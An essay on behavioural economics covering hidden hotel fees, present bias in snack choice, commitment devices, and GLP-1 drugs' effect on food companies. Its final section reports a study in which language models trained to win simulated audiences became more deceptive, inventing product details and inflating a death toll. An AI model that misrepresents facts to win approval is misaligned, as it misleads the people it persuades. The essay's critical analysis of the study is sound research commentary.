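An honest hotel that charges $100 and includes the extras for free attracts nobody. Naive guests see a room that costs $24 more than its rivals' rooms, and informed guests would rather pay $86 elsewhere. If the honest hotel advertises its rivals' fees, the naive guests who understand the advertisements also go to the rivals and pay $86. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". It directly answers Galles, because no company in this example can profit from protecting the buyer.

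The hotels don't profit from the trick either, since competition makes them return all the money through lower room prices. Compared with honest pricing, naive guests lose $16 each, informed guests gain $14, and the effort of avoiding fees wastes an average of $4 per guest. Another analysis, *Phorced to phish*, uses game theory to argue that phishing can benefit consumers, as it benefits the informed guests here.

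The result holds only if enough guests are naive. A hotel could openly charge $10 for the extras, and every guest would pay it, because avoiding the extras would cost at least as much. Hidden fees bring in more than this only if more than a quarter of guests are naive, since 0.25 × $40 = $10. If only 20% were naive, hotels would earn more by advertising a $90 room with $10 extras.

Learning can also remove a firm's incentive to hide fees. Suppose each guest visits four times. Open pricing brings in $10 per visit, or $40 per guest. If naive guests learn to avoid a hidden fee after paying it once, hiding the fee brings in only $24 per guest. If they learn only after paying it twice, hiding the fee brings in $48 per guest, which is more than open pricing.

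Gabaix and Laibson cite a study in which bank customers paid fewer fees the longer they had held their accounts, so people seem to learn to avoid them. But new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and companies invent new fees. Alexia Gaudeul and Sugden suggested in 2012 that buyers could also limit exploitation by refusing offers that are hard to compare, because companies would then have a reason to price their products in a standard way.

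Inkjet printers fit the model well. Gabaix and Laibson report that over a printer's life, the ink costs ten times as much as the printer, and that only 3% of owners claimed to have known the cost of printing when they bought their printer. A free mobile game that charges for a virtual pet's food could work the same way. The model doesn't fit a bag of chips, because the snack company doesn't receive the money the buyer later spends on medical care and so can't use it to lower the price of the chips.

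### When the harmful snack wins

Snacks are a different case because the harm comes later and nobody profits from it directly. Suppose two snacks have the same price. One gives 5 units of pleasure now and 6 units of harm later, so the buyer ends up 1 unit worse off. The other gives 3 units of pleasure now and 1 unit of harm later, for a gain of 2. Buyers multiply later harm by a factor β, which is 1 for someone who gives the future full weight and 0 for someone who ignores it.

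A buyer chooses the harmful snack if 5 − 6β is greater than 3 − β, which happens only when β is below 0.4:

| β | How good the harmful snack seems | How good the milder snack seems | What the buyer really gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 2.7 | −1 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.3 | +2 |
| 1 | −1.0 | 2.0 | +2 |

Someone with a β of 0.7 underrates later harm by 30%, but a firm can't exploit this weakness with the harmful snack while the milder one is on the shelf. If the harmful snack were the only one, this person would value it at 0.8, buy it, and end up worse off. Competition therefore protects them, which is the opposite of what Akerlof and Shiller would lead one to expect.

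Kling complains that the book gives no way to predict which markets will exploit people, but the example suggests a rough one. The cutoff for β is the difference in pleasure between the two products divided by the difference in harm, here 2/5, or 0.4. If the maker of the milder snack raises its pleasure from 3 to 4, the cutoff falls to 0.2, and fewer people choose the harmful one. If the maker of the harmful snack raises its pleasure from 5 to 6, the cutoff rises to 0.6. Taste testing can therefore help either maker. Exploitation is most likely where no firm can remove the harm without removing most of the pleasure. Removing the harm while keeping most of the pleasure is easier with cola than with cookies.

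The value of β for food is hard to pin down. In a 2015 experiment, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger estimated it at about 0.9 for tedious work, far above 0.4. But temptation may be stronger with food, and people may not know about the harm. Someone with a β of 0.7 who believes only half of the harm acts like someone with a β of 0.35, and buys the wrong snack. A warning label could fix that without changing the person's self-control.

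### Diet drinks and self-control for sale

Diet soda is good evidence that companies can also compete to offer less harmful products. Royal Crown began selling Diet Rite across the United States in 1962, and its success led Coca-Cola and Pepsi to bring out diet colas within about a year. Competition forced rivals to follow, as Akerlof and Shiller describe, but in this case it gave more choice to people who wanted less sugar.

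People still seem to drink more sugary soda than is good for them, however, even though supermarkets also sell sugar-free versions. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky attribute about a third of Americans' soda drinking to mistakes, and value the harm that drinkers overlook at roughly a cent an ounce, or about a quarter of the price. If these rough estimates are right, most soda sales don't depend on mistakes, but a large minority do.

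If people know they have a weakness, companies can sell them protection from it. One form of protection is a commitment device, an arrangement that restricts one's own later choices. In a trial in the Philippines, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a urine test for nicotine after six months. Only 11% signed up, but smokers who were offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers who weren't.

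Janet Schwartz and colleagues (2014) found more interest in a trial with South African households that already got a discount on healthy food. The researchers offered to take the discount away from households that didn't buy more healthy food, and 36% accepted. These households then raised the healthy share of their groceries by about 3.5 percentage points. They had nothing to gain financially, so they must have wanted the pressure. Most households turned the offer down, perhaps because they had no problem to solve or didn't recognize one.

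A company can also exploit people's wish for self-control. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier (2006) found that gym members on monthly contracts paid more than $17 a visit, although they could have bought a pass at $10 a visit. Many had probably expected to go more often than they did.

### Weight-loss drugs change the customer

Drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy mimic GLP-1, a hormone that signals fullness to the brain. A person who takes one can decide once a week to want less food every day, so the drug is a bit like a commitment device. The drugs also give companies a new kind of customer to test their products on.

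Hristakeva, Liaukonyte and Feler studied what these customers buy, using survey answers linked to purchase records. According to the abstract, quoted by Human Progress, households with at least one user cut their grocery spending by 5.3% within six months, and higher-income households cut it by 8.2%. Spending on savory snacks fell by 10.1%. They compared 2,602 of these households with the same number of similar ones that didn't start the drugs, according to CED Clinic's *The No-Hunger Games*.

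The study was not randomized, so some of the change could come from people who had resolved to eat better anyway. The larger fall in snacks fits the idea that snack sales depend heavily on appetite and craving. It doesn't show that firms had been exploiting people with snacks, because someone with less appetite might well give up chips before giving up dinner. People's willingness to pay for a drug that makes them want less, and to put up with its side effects, is better evidence of a weakness.

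Food companies have noticed the effects of GLP-1 drugs. The consultancy Brand Finance estimates that the drugs put $73 billion of value at risk worldwide and that Lay's is the most exposed food brand, according to *GLP-1 drugs put $73B in global food value at risk, report finds* (Doering, 2026). This is a forecast rather than a loss, but *Impulse interrupted* (Best, 2026) reports early signs that the drugs are reducing sales of indulgent snacks.

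Some companies have responded with new products and labels. In 2025, Conagra began putting an "On Track" badge on some Healthy Choice frozen meals to mark them as suitable for people taking GLP-1 drugs. Zimmerman (2026), in *The problem with ‘GLP-1 friendly’ food labels*, quotes an industry executive's warning that these customers are "not a monolith", so a single label may suit some of them badly. PepsiCo is adding protein and fiber to snacks and drinks, but Doering (2026), in *Inside PepsiCo’s functional food strategy*, reports that these add to its core products rather than replace them. The two-snack example would predict this when customers differ in β, because a company can sell each group the product it prefers.

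Companies are also looking for the new customers' bliss points. *How weight-loss drugs could make junk foods healthier for everyone* (Ceurstemont, 2026) describes focus groups that the flavor company IFF ran with American users of these drugs. Many had become more sensitive to sweet, salty and bitter tastes. They preferred a little sugar to intense sweeteners, and smooth, light, slightly creamy food to anything dry or chewy.

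This could lead to food with less sugar and salt, and other shoppers might come to like it too. But soft food is also quick to eat, and people in the Dutch trial of eating speed ate more of it. A company that tests only how much users like the food could partly undo the drug's effect. Users also need plenty of nutrients in small portions, which a taste panel doesn't measure.

### Language models that compete for customers

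*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competition for an audience makes AI systems less honest. Two small language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. A model wrote two versions of each text, and an audience of 20 characters played by another AI chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred.

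The table shows the results for a training method that also taught the models to predict the audience's comments. The gain is how far above 50% the trained model scored in head-to-head contests with its untrained version. A separate AI checked the messages for misrepresentation or disinformation:

| Task | Model | Gain, percentage points | Deceptive before training | Deceptive after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
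| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one case, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. As with sycophancy, the training rewarded only what the audience liked.

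El and Zou conclude that competition creates a race to the bottom, but their sales results only weakly support this. Llama became much better at selling and only slightly more deceptive. Qwen's deception rose by a larger proportion, but it sold hardly any better. On social media, Llama became more popular and more accurate.

People also compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. At a deception rate of about 2.6%, about 24 of its descriptions would have been deceptive. Even if all 24 won because of their false claims, the trained model would still have won most of the other comparisons, so it must have succeeded mainly by writing pitches that people liked better for other reasons.

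The experiment also left out most of the checks that critics of Akerlof and Shiller say keep sellers honest. The simulated customers never received the product, so they couldn't find out that the watch case wasn't silicone, return it or warn anyone else. A more informative version would let them do all three and then choose among the same sellers again, to test whether the models that had learned to deceive still won customers.
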